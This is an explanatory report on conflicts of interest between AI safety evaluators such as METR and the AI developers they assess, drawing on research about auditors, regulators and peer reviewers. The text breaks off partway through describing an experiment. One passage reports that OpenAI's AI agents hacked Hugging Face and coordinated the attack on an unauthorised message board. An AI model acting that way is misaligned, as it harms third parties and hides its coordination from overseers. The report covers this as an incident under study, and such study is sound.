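# Friendships between AI safety researchers and AI developers, and how conflicts of interest are managed

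## What a conflict of interest is, and why AI safety researchers know the people they study

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is done inside developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Other researchers study those companies from outside. Evaluators test a developer's models or review its safety practices, and academics, officials, grantmakers and journalists also follow the companies. Many of these outsiders have friends, former colleagues, housemates or partners who work at a developer. These ties help them understand what the companies are doing but also create conflicts of interest.

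Suppose an evaluator is reviewing a developer's safety report on a new model, and the report's lead author is her friend and former flatmate. She notices that a central argument rests on a test the developer ran only once. She could reasonably call this a serious gap, or a limitation that the company should fix next time. The harsher description may embarrass her friend in front of his managers, while the milder one may leave readers too confident. She may well choose correctly, but her readers can't tell whether the friendship influenced her, and she may not be sure herself.

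### Primary interests, secondary interests and risk

The vocabulary for her situation comes largely from medicine, where industry money supports research that doctors and patients rely on. In the New England Journal of Medicine article *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) put more weight on risk. Under its definition, people must reasonably believe that the circumstances create a substantial risk of undue influence, given what has happened in similar cases.

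The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve. For the evaluator, that means accurate and candid findings about AI systems and the companies that make them. Secondary interests are everything else that might sway her. Thompson's examples include money, professional advancement, favours for friends and family, and help for students and colleagues. He regards most of these as legitimate, even desirable, within limits. The evaluator's friendship is objectionable only if it outweighs accuracy when she writes her review.

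Thompson distinguishes conflicts of interest from dilemmas between two primary interests. An evaluator might hesitate to publish her findings because the details might help criminals attack a system. Both considerations are part of her job, and neither has priority in advance. If the findings might upset a friend, however, she has a conflict of interest, because it is clear from the start that they should take priority over the friend's feelings.

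A conflict of interest depends on circumstances, so it exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. Saying that an evaluator has one is therefore not a judgment of her character. People accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let it affect them. Thompson answers that the rules are deliberately designed to avoid inquiries into motives. Such an inquiry would intrude on many people's privacy and rarely reach a reliable conclusion, because professional decisions have several causes and people do not always know their own motives. Both problems are worse with friendship than with money, because a long friendship is harder to inspect than a bank statement.

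Thompson objects to another reply, that readers should judge the work and ignore the circumstances behind it. He argues that many of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Readers of evaluators' work often cannot assess it either, since the evidence may be confidential company data that they will never see. Thompson adds that conflict-of-interest policies are meant to sustain public confidence as well as protect judgement. Even sound research can fail to persuade anyone if the conditions in which it was done look bad enough.

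Most rules focus on money. Thompson explains that money is no more corrupting than other interests, but it is relatively objective and easy to count, so institutions can regulate it more effectively and fairly. A company can limit how many shares someone holds, but it has no comparable way to measure affection. Rules written for payments therefore tend to miss non-financial conflicts, which arise from a relationship, loyalty, rivalry or belief. These conflicts can also push an evaluator towards harshness, for example if the evaluator left the company after a bitter quarrel. Financial and non-financial conflicts can also overlap, as when a researcher's spouse holds shares in the company under review.

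Thompson rejects the common distinction between "actual" and merely "perceived" conflicts of interest. He argues that every conflict of interest involves perception, because the concept describes how things stand for people who cannot know what is in the decision-maker's mind. Calling a conflict "actual" only when the secondary interest prevailed confuses the risk with the offence, which may be negligence, misconduct or bribery. Speaking loosely of appearances also lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge against someone who has acted properly. He would instead base the charge on objective rules that reasonable people apply to publicly available facts. On this view, the evaluator in the example has a conflict of interest whether or not it biased her, but she would have none if readers had only imagined the friendship.

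Thompson measures the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. A researcher who runs an automated test with fixed scoring has less room to favour a friend than one who decides whether a company's safety argument is adequate. Thompson also says institutions must sometimes accept a conflict to serve the primary interest. His example is a scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent on it, and whose help in designing the trial may be needed to get valid results. Defenders of close ties in AI safety make a similar argument.

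### Who studies the developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the evaluator at the centre of recent arguments. It says it studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free. Apollo Research also tests advanced models, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for this work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Governments have their own bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

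Donors fund much of the nonprofit work. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with strong links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI. Transformer, a specialist publication on AI, disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Journalists who cover the field can thus share a funder with the researchers they write about.

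### Why the ties are so dense

The field's history partly explains this. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the study of existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Those who took it seriously worked for nearly a decade with few colleagues outside their own circle, and built separate training programmes, funding channels and online forums. Some of them later joined or founded the organisations that now examine one another. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluation still consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

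Geography adds to these ties because funders and researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often in the same few buildings. METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Transformer's article suggests that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading developer. Some people in effective altruism, and in the overlapping "rationalist" community that grew up around online writing about reasoning and AI, live with, date and socialise online only with each other. Academics also marry each other, as the article points out, but in AI safety one partner may have the job of checking the other's employer.

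Hiring acquaintances then reproduces the network. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that a stranger needs vetting, whereas taking on someone he already knows is "just so much easier". This is a sensible way to save time, and the temptation must be strong in a field whose members think they have little time. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage if they have no friends in the field, even though they also have fewer conflicts of interest for that reason.

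Expertise is the hardest of these causes to remove. The developers build the systems, so people who have worked for them know the most about how training and safeguards operate in practice. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the safety arguments METR assesses increasingly depend on details of how a model was trained, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who previously worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed. His remark suggests that this overlap would occur in any small enough technical field and has little to do with the social habits of Berkeley.

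METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Barnes built the team after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and it became METR in December 2023. TIME reported that she wanted a neutral third party to carry out evaluations, and that she described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Researchers who used to work at a developer can evidently have grievances as well as loyalties, and in either case they usually have friends from their time there.

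People have also moved in the other direction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy had already disclosed family and household ties to OpenAI's staff when it announced a grant to that company in 2017, before Anthropic existed.

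### The dispute over METR's independence

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report, appeared on August 26. Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was Redwood's chief scientist, and METR now lists him among its own staff.

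On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, and named METR as a possible evaluator. He compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Scrutiny of METR's connections followed within days.

In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that Cotra, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) pointed out that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and listed David Sacks, a technology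 adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics.

METR replied that it takes no funding from leading developers, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. No investigator was therefore married to a sitting board member during the work. That timing does not remove the conflict as Thompson defines it, because a possible appointment can be a secondary interest before anyone announces it. Marriage is also an especially close and lasting relationship, and the investigators had considerable discretion because they were interpreting behaviour rather than reading off a score. However, three people signed the report, which limits how much any one of them could have skewed it. None of this is evidence that the marriage altered a finding.

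The blogger SE Gyges (2026) made the case against METR at greater length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, starting from METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges praised METR's candour but held it to the standard of financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, as would a manager with such ties who controls the accountant's career. Gyges added that bank supervisors work for a government and have legal power, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The comparison with auditors is a fair test of Amodei's analogy, but it is less useful for deciding what METR should do next, because AI evaluation lacks accountancy's large supply of qualified people who don't know those they assess.

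Other critics focused on METR's funding. In a post that drew nearly five million views, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz has said that the shares sit entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that they did not literally go to his organisation. Gyges found that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that METR would receive the money, but conceded that there was no proof. The funding link is real but indirect, and it gives less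 reason to doubt METR than the personal ties that METR itself reports.

According to NPR, METR had disclosed in one evaluation report that some of the staff and collaborators involved "have close personal relationships with AI company staff", and that METR's access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

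Evaluators from outside this social circle bring different conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first partner for placing evaluators inside the company was Accenture, a consulting firm with fewer social ties to the field. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to corporate customers, which gives Accenture a commercial stake in Anthropic's success.

METR's later conduct does little to settle the argument. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, even as Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, noted that Anthropic's redactions had limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. The finding was awkward for a company urging restraint, but Anthropic was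 also about to sell shares to the public, and investors do not usually object to rapid technical progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

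## How friendship changes a researcher's judgement

Most research on conflicts of interest describes people who lean towards those they are close to while sincerely believing that they are being fair. This is harder to catch than a researcher knowingly softening a finding as a favour. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) named the process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, written after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen had approved its misleading accounts. They argued that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among professionals, and that most people who give way never notice the pressures building up on them.

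### Moral seduction

Moral seduction starts with motivated reasoning, in which people demand less proof for a conclusion they want to reach. They concentrate on the evidence in its favour and examine contrary evidence more critically when they cannot ignore it. The evaluator reviewing her friend's safety report might ask whether the single test behind its central argument was well designed, find that it was, and move on. If she disliked the author, she might instead ask whether the result would hold up on a second run, and find that nobody knows. Both questions are reasonable, so she could defend either review with a clear conscience.

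Judging someone else's work, rather than producing her own, may make it easier for a researcher to favour a friend. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Auditors mostly judge accounts their clients prepared, and evaluators often judge safety arguments that developers wrote.

Friendship also brings cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct. An evaluator may believe that a company is endangering the public and that her friend who works there is careful and decent. She can relieve the discomfort by accepting that decent people sometimes do harmful work, or by deciding that the company is less dangerous than she thought. Changing her mind about the company strains the friendship less, and outsiders can't tell whether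 she did it for that reason or because of good evidence.

The bias can build up over years. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice that barely stays within the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor doesn't object because that would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did. At every stage, objecting would disappoint people the auditor works with daily, whereas exposure is uncertain and far off.

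This example is a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and the article gives no year-by-year record of the real audits. But AI evaluation is similar in that the same people may review successive models from one developer. An evaluator who accepts a poorly supported argument for a weak model will find it awkward to reject the same argument for a stronger one.

Whether having to justify one's conclusions is a good safeguard depends on the audience. When people know what a powerful audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their conclusions towards it and find reasons for doing so. They think more self-critically when they respect the audience's expertise and cannot easily guess its views. An evaluator who discusses her drafts mainly with friends at the developer has an expert audience, but she can usually guess their views.

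According to this theory, professionals who deny any bias are usually sincere. In 2000 a representative of American accountants assured the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that accountants' own finances would never influence them. The theory predicts such assurances, so they are little evidence either way. It is also hard to refute in any single case, because it is consistent with both denying bias and admitting it. To test it, researchers have to compare people with and without a conflict of interest.

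### Cultural capture

Moral seduction describes how one person's judgement slips, whereas James Kwak, a law professor, tried to explain how whole agencies adopt the views of the industry they oversee. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he asked why American regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve or think like those it oversees. Traditional theories attribute it to material rewards such as bribes or the prospect of a well-paid job. Kwak thought that many officials had come to believe that what suited the banks suited the public, and he proposed that identity, status and relationships had helped to persuade them.

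People are more inclined to trust members of their own group, even when the group means very little. Kwak cites experiments in which participants favoured people whom the researchers had assigned to their group on trivial grounds. In one study of Swiss officer training, participants trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. When a team from a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook another visitor for one of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the visitor, who worked for the bank's regular regulator.

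The group an evaluator identifies with also affects whose word she accepts without checking. She can legitimately think of herself as a representative of the public, or as a member of the AI safety field, in which case the developer's safety staff are her colleagues.

Status matters most when a question is hard to settle on its merits. Bank regulators who could not follow the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and new theories that famous economists endorsed. Kwak suggests that the prestige and wealth of finance made the bankers' view even more attractive. Evaluators may face a similar choice when a developer's argument depends on unpublished research by well-known scientists, though evaluators with strong technical skills should rely less on reputation than those regulators did.

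Relationships affect judgement through ordinary sympathy. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote after a meeting with US Treasury officials that he had left with more sympathy for them than he had arrived with, and had therefore "been corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar meeting and noted that the only material benefit was cookies. He also cites a study in which supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues behind them, who could watch them work. The effect disappeared when the cashiers' shifts rarely overlapped, which suggests that people care most about the opinion of those they will meet again.

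Such pressure could favour either side of an argument, but regulators met one side far more often. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that over 90% of 475 recent meetings had probably been with larger institutions or corporations. An evaluator's meetings are likely to be similarly one-sided. She needs to talk to the developer's engineers every week during a project, but may never meet anyone who represents the people a dangerous system would harm.

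The laboratory studies Kwak relies on show that identity, status and relationships can influence people, but not that any of these influenced a particular banking rule. Regulators had respectable economic arguments for what they did, and some may have found them convincing. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, writing that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. When an evaluator comes to agree with a developer, it is similarly unclear whether their relationship influenced her, since she may have heard a good argument.

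### Experiments on taking sides

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared people whose situations differed in only one respect. Their first experiment involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer and a company had proposed a treatment that tested the limits of those rules. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

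This gap appeared even though the auditors never met a client or had to defend an answer, and even though the title on their consent form showed that the study was about independence and bias. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. It made no difference whether they gave their own valuation before or after judging the company's figures, which is weak evidence against the idea that bias enters mainly when people approve someone else's proposal.

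The second experiment put 112 students and members of the public in Pittsburgh into groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company called E-Settle, each advised by an agent. All four read the same information. After advising in public, each agent wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents were told to be completely impartial, and they earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million estimate from a panel of eight professors. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

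The agents knew their roles had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Each agent had already seen a figure from the person they advised, which may have anchored their own, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for those figures.

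How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their side's gains, and others hoped that the buyer or seller would reward them with future business. Moore and colleagues suggest that cognitive dissonance may explain this result. People who argue a case for money can tell themselves that they did it for the money, whereas people who argue it out of loyalty have no such excuse and may start to believe what they said. If that is right, an evaluator who takes no payment from developers can still be biased by loyalty, which is harder for her to notice than a financial interest.

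The third experiment is the most relevant to friendship because it varied personal closeness. Some agents never met the person they advised, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and the rest first chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns, hobbies and interests. Agents again favoured their own side, with average valuations of $16.5 million for sellers and $11.3 million for buyers, but those who had chatted were not significantly more biased than the others. Agents who never met the person they advised leaned about $1.4 million towards that person's side, compared with $3.5 million for everyone else, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

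These experiments show that taking a side distorts private judgement, but not that liking someone does. A few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for a long friendship, which experimenters cannot assign at random. An evaluator is also not her friend's agent, so the results apply to her only if the friendship leads her to take a side, as Kwak's account of identity suggests it might.

### Directors, auditors and peer reviewers

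Field studies look at real ties, although the people in them chose their own connections. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) examined the boards of America's 100 largest companies between 1996 and 2005. Boards set the chief executive's pay and can dismiss him, and the usual definition treats directors as independent if they have no financial or family ties to him. By that standard, 87% of boards had an independent majority. Hwang and Kim then inferred social ties, mainly when a director and the chief executive shared at least two of university, military service, home region, academic subject and industry. When they also excluded directors with social ties, the share of boards with an independent majority fell to 62%.

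Chief executives with boards that passed both tests earned about $3.3 million less a year, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Their pay and their risk of dismissal also depended more on how well the company performed. High pay may have a more innocent explanation, which is that companies are paying for useful contacts. *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex* (Engelberg, Gao and Parsons, 2012) found that each extra connection to an executive or director outside the company raised a chief executive's pay by about $17,000, and that this premium was unrelated to several measures of how well companies were governed. Useful contacts could explain a large salary, but they less easily explain why a chief executive with friends on the board is less likely to be dismissed after bad results. The main weakness of Hwang and Kim's study is that shared background is only a proxy for friendship, and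 some of the directors it counts as tied may have disliked the chief executive.

A friend's favourable verdict might also reflect better information, which can be tested by checking whether such verdicts later prove right. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) did this with Chinese companies in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*. Auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially when the company was in financial trouble. These auditors' clients were also more likely to revise their reported earnings downward later. If school ties had mainly helped auditors learn the truth, their favourable opinions should have held up better than other auditors', but they held up worse.

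The connected auditors also earned higher fees. *Guanxi and Auditing*, CUHK Business School's summary of this work, says the fees probably reflect executives returning a favour, and quotes Donghui Wu, one of the researchers, on "collusion" between the two sides. Collusion is a harsher explanation than moral seduction. A later correction to the accounts shows that the auditor was too lenient, but not whether she knew it. The effect was weaker at large audit firms and where the auditor was based far from the client.

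Wang, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Do alumni relationships between executive directors and auditors matter for financial reporting quality?*, found a similar pattern in Chinese data from 2009 to 2019. Companies manipulated their reported earnings more when a director and the auditor had attended the same university. He, Pittman and colleagues (2017), in *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, studied auditors' ties to the audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees the audit. The CUHK summary reports that these ties did more harm than good, even though a friendly committee could help an auditor stand up to management.

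Useful information does travel through such friendships. *It's a Small World* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that fund managers with social ties to a company's auditors held more of its shares and earned better returns. But the benefit went to the fund managers and their clients, not to readers of the audit report. Likewise, a researcher can learn a great deal from friends without her published work becoming any more candid.

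Scientists who review one another's work are culturally closer to AI safety researchers, since they also often judge people they know. Wennerås and Wold (1997) studied a Swedish competition for medical research fellowships. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* that reviewers in this competition gave applicants from their own institution a "friendship bonus" of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A later study of the same competition put the bonus at 15%. But fellowships depend on predictions about a person's future work, and the reviewers may have had private knowledge that justified the higher scores.

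Teplitskiy and colleagues reduced that possibility by studying finished papers, where every reviewer sees the same text. They used 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge whether the science is valid and ignore its importance. They measured closeness by co-authorship, counting a co-author as one step from the author and a co-author's co-author as two. Each step closer added about 0.11 points to a reviewer's score on a scale from 1 to 4.

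Reviewers two steps away also gave more favourable reviews than those further off, although neither group had much to gain from doing the author a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that favouritism could not fully explain this. They think that scientists who work near each other tend to share a school of thought, and so find each other's methods and assumptions more convincing. If so, excluding an author's closest colleagues from the review would leave much of the bias in place. The study has no independent measure of quality, so it cannot show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too severe.

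Knowing a subject well does not in itself make reviewers lenient. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers scored applications more harshly the closer their expertise was to the subject. Experts see flaws that others miss. The leniency that Teplitskiy and colleagues observed may therefore depend on recognising the author, or on a shared outlook that a measure of expertise does not capture.

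### When closeness improves judgement

If people who know each other gain knowledge as well as bias, keeping them apart could make decisions worse. The economist Danielle Li tested this at the US National Institutes of Health, which relies on panels of scientists to choose the medical research it funds. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) separated the two effects using the number of citations the research later received, which the panels could not see. Bias alone would lead a reviewer to favour applicants in her own area whether their work turned out well or badly, while better information would help her tell strong projects from weak ones.

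Li found both bias and expertise in reviewers' decisions. Each additional permanent panel member who had cited an applicant's work raised the applicant's chance of funding by 2.2%, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues' account of her results. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that funding decisions matched later citations more closely when reviewers worked in related fields and had cited the applicants. Li judged that the benefits of expertise were at least as large as the costs of bias, and warned that seeking impartial reviewers could make decisions worse.

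Li's result is the best evidence for letting evaluators stay close to developers, because the measure could have shown closeness to be harmful and did not. But citing someone's papers is a much weaker tie than living with them or being married to them, and it comes with directly relevant knowledge. A friendship with a developer's engineer may give an evaluator no technical insight beyond what documents and formal interviews provide.

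The two jobs also differ in which mistakes matter. A funding panel chooses among many applicants, and it does some harm both by rejecting good projects and by funding poor ones. A safety evaluator's main job is to find faults, and missing a serious one may be far worse than raising a false alarm. The same mixture of knowledge and bias could therefore improve a panel's decisions on balance but make an evaluator's worse. Li also told the American Economic Association that a field which looks like an old boys' club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. Citation counts for funded projects would not show this effect.

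In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who leads Redwood Research, divided people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI into "radicals" and "moderates". Radicals campaign for burdensome restrictions, such as a pause in development. Moderates like him try to persuade companies to adopt safety measures that are fairly easy to adopt. He agreed with the common complaint that moderates end up too friendly to AI companies, but argued from his own experience that the work greatly improves their thinking.

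Moderates' advantage comes from their audience. Company staff know the technology and their own employer well, so they notice when someone bluffs and can attack a particular step in an argument. Moderates also ask for specific changes and can see whether the company makes them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who have less time and knowledge to test what they hear. Shlegeris thinks many people in radical advocacy become careless as a result and repeat slogans for their side. He did not extend his argument to developers' employees, because he believes working inside a company carries substantial risks for one's thinking.

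A commenter replied that friendliness itself has a large effect, because the better you know people and the more time you spend with them, the more dissonance you must overcome to see them as doing harm. The commenter considered this the most basic force behind regulatory capture and thought it probably affects agreeable people most. Someone responded that moderates mainly deal with companies' safety researchers, who are generally not doing bad things. Any distortion might therefore reach moderates second-hand, through safety staff who have grown used to cooperating with the rest of the company. The first commenter accepted that this weakened the point.

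Friendship with a developer's safety staff is a greater risk to an evaluator's judgement than to Shlegeris's. He wants the staff to adopt his ideas, so he has little reason to pass judgement on the staff themselves, but an evaluator may have to judge their work, such as a report written by her former flatmate.

Another commenter argued that contact with company staff can skew moderates' judgement even without affection. Moderates get constant feedback, but it comes from reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies", so over time they may rely on assumptions that the staff never question and accept limits that the staff regard as fixed. An informed audience will quickly correct a false claim about how a model was trained, but is much less likely to challenge the assumption that the company should be training it at all. Teplitskiy and colleagues' work on schools of thought suggests that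 peer review has the same weakness, since the reviewers best placed to check the details may also share the author's premises.

Shlegeris's critics disagreed about whether a past forecast supported their case. Open Philanthropy had put the median date for human-level AI at about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping advanced AI development, argued that moderates had believed this because it sounded reasonable among people who socialised together. Others in the thread objected that he was exaggerating how firmly people had believed the forecast, and that calling the error obvious in retrospect proved little. Shlegeris replied that his argument did not apply to 2020, when people were not yet pressing AI companies for specific safety changes. Outsiders make bad forecasts too, so a bad forecast from a close-knit group is at most weak evidence that the group's habits caused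 the error.

Shlegeris was also asked for results. He answered that companies were researching AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do, and to some extent planning to use it. One commenter doubted that the companies had needed outsiders to suggest it. Even if they had, influence on a company is evidence that its staff found an argument useful, but little evidence of whether the person making the argument can still see the company's faults. Moderates who do see those faults may not be free to mention them in public, and Shlegeris agreed that maintaining a relationship restricts what they can say.

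### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

No controlled study appears to have tested whether AI safety researchers judge their friends' employers more gently, so the case that they do rests on comparisons with other professions. Auditing is the closest, because auditors and evaluators both check a company's claims for readers who cannot. Guan and colleagues found that auditors with school ties were more lenient than those without. Clients pay their auditors, whereas METR takes no payment from AI companies, but payment alone does not explain the difference in leniency, because clients paid both groups of auditors.

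Chinese auditors are a weaker comparison for AI evaluators. According to the CUHK summary, China has weak law enforcement and an economy that depends heavily on personal connections, and stricter enforcement elsewhere might restrain auditors more. But AI evaluation has few binding rules, so this difference may matter less for AI evaluators than for auditors in the United States.

The measured effects are also modest. Eight extra approvals per hundred cases, or a tenth of a point for each step of closeness, would not turn a disastrous safety report into a good one, but they would matter in borderline cases, such as whether a single test is enough to support a claim. Evaluators meet many such cases because they often have to decide whether evidence is adequate without an agreed threshold.

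The direction of the bias is harder to carry over from auditing to AI evaluation than its size. An executive wants a clean audit, so leniency helps the auditor's friend. An evaluator's friend at a developer often works on safety, and may want a severe report because they are losing an argument with managers about how much testing a model needs. Friendship might then lead the evaluator to stress the dangers that her friend's team worries about and be lenient about the team's own mistakes. The report could look tough on the company despite this bias.

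## What it costs a researcher to criticise friends

An evaluator reviewing a friend's work may miss a serious fault, notice it and keep quiet, or mention it so mildly that readers pass over it. Readers see only a lenient report, so they can't tell which happened. Motivated reasoning can explain why she missed a fault. But when she keeps quiet or softens her wording, she knows at least part of what she is holding back, and she usually holds it back because saying it would be unpleasant.

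Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example has decided that her former flatmate's single test is not enough. She may feel that loyalty requires her not to embarrass him in public. She may feel guilty about harming his standing with his managers, and ungrateful if he once helped her find a job or spent evenings explaining how his company trains its models. If he takes it badly, she could lose him and some of the friends they share. She may also dread their next meeting, which could be the following morning if they work in the same building. These feelings all make it tempting to say less about the test, though none of them is a reason to think it was adequate.

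### Reluctance to give bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied a simple version of this problem in 1970. Their 36 participants thought they had come to compare deodorants, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. They then learned that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for some very good news or some very bad news, and an actor playing Lester came in. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 told him he had a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything more.

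In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Mary Conlee seated each participant with two other people, one of whom was expecting news. If that person returned first after the news arrived, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other person returned first, 85% of participants said what kind of news it was. Similarly, an evaluator may complain freely to colleagues about a developer's weak test but hesitate to mention it to the friend who ran it.

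Psychologists disagree about whether people who hesitate to give bad news are sparing the listener's feelings or protecting their own image. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give someone a test result. Those who believed the test-taker could see them were slower to give bad results than good ones, while those who believed they were out of sight were equally quick with both, which suggests that the first group was worried about how they looked. The results of a later experiment with 309 people were better explained by a private fear of causing distress. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, a field experiment from 1979, also found some reluctance when nobody was watching. The researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. People sent on more of the cards with good news than with bad, though only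 when the news was important, and not in Madrid. Letting an evaluator criticise anonymously should help a lot if she is mainly worried about her image, but less if she mainly hates upsetting people.

Friendship may add less to this reluctance than one would expect. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (Dibble and Levine, 2013), 165 women each told either a close friend or a stranger that she had scored 6 or 17 out of 20 on a test. They hesitated over the bad score, but no more with friends than with strangers. However, they were passing on a mark that someone else had apparently given, so a friend had little reason to resent them, whereas an evaluator has to defend her own judgement.

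### How people soften criticism

*Truth and Investment* (DePaulo and Bell, 1996) describes an experiment closer to the evaluator's situation. In it, 94 psychology students each picked the two paintings they liked most and the two they liked least from a set of 19, and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed all four with a woman playing an art student. She said that one of the liked paintings and one of the disliked ones were special to her, either because she had painted them or because they were favourites. The researchers told a third of the participants to be honest, since artists can learn only from real reactions. They told another third to be polite, and gave the rest no instructions.

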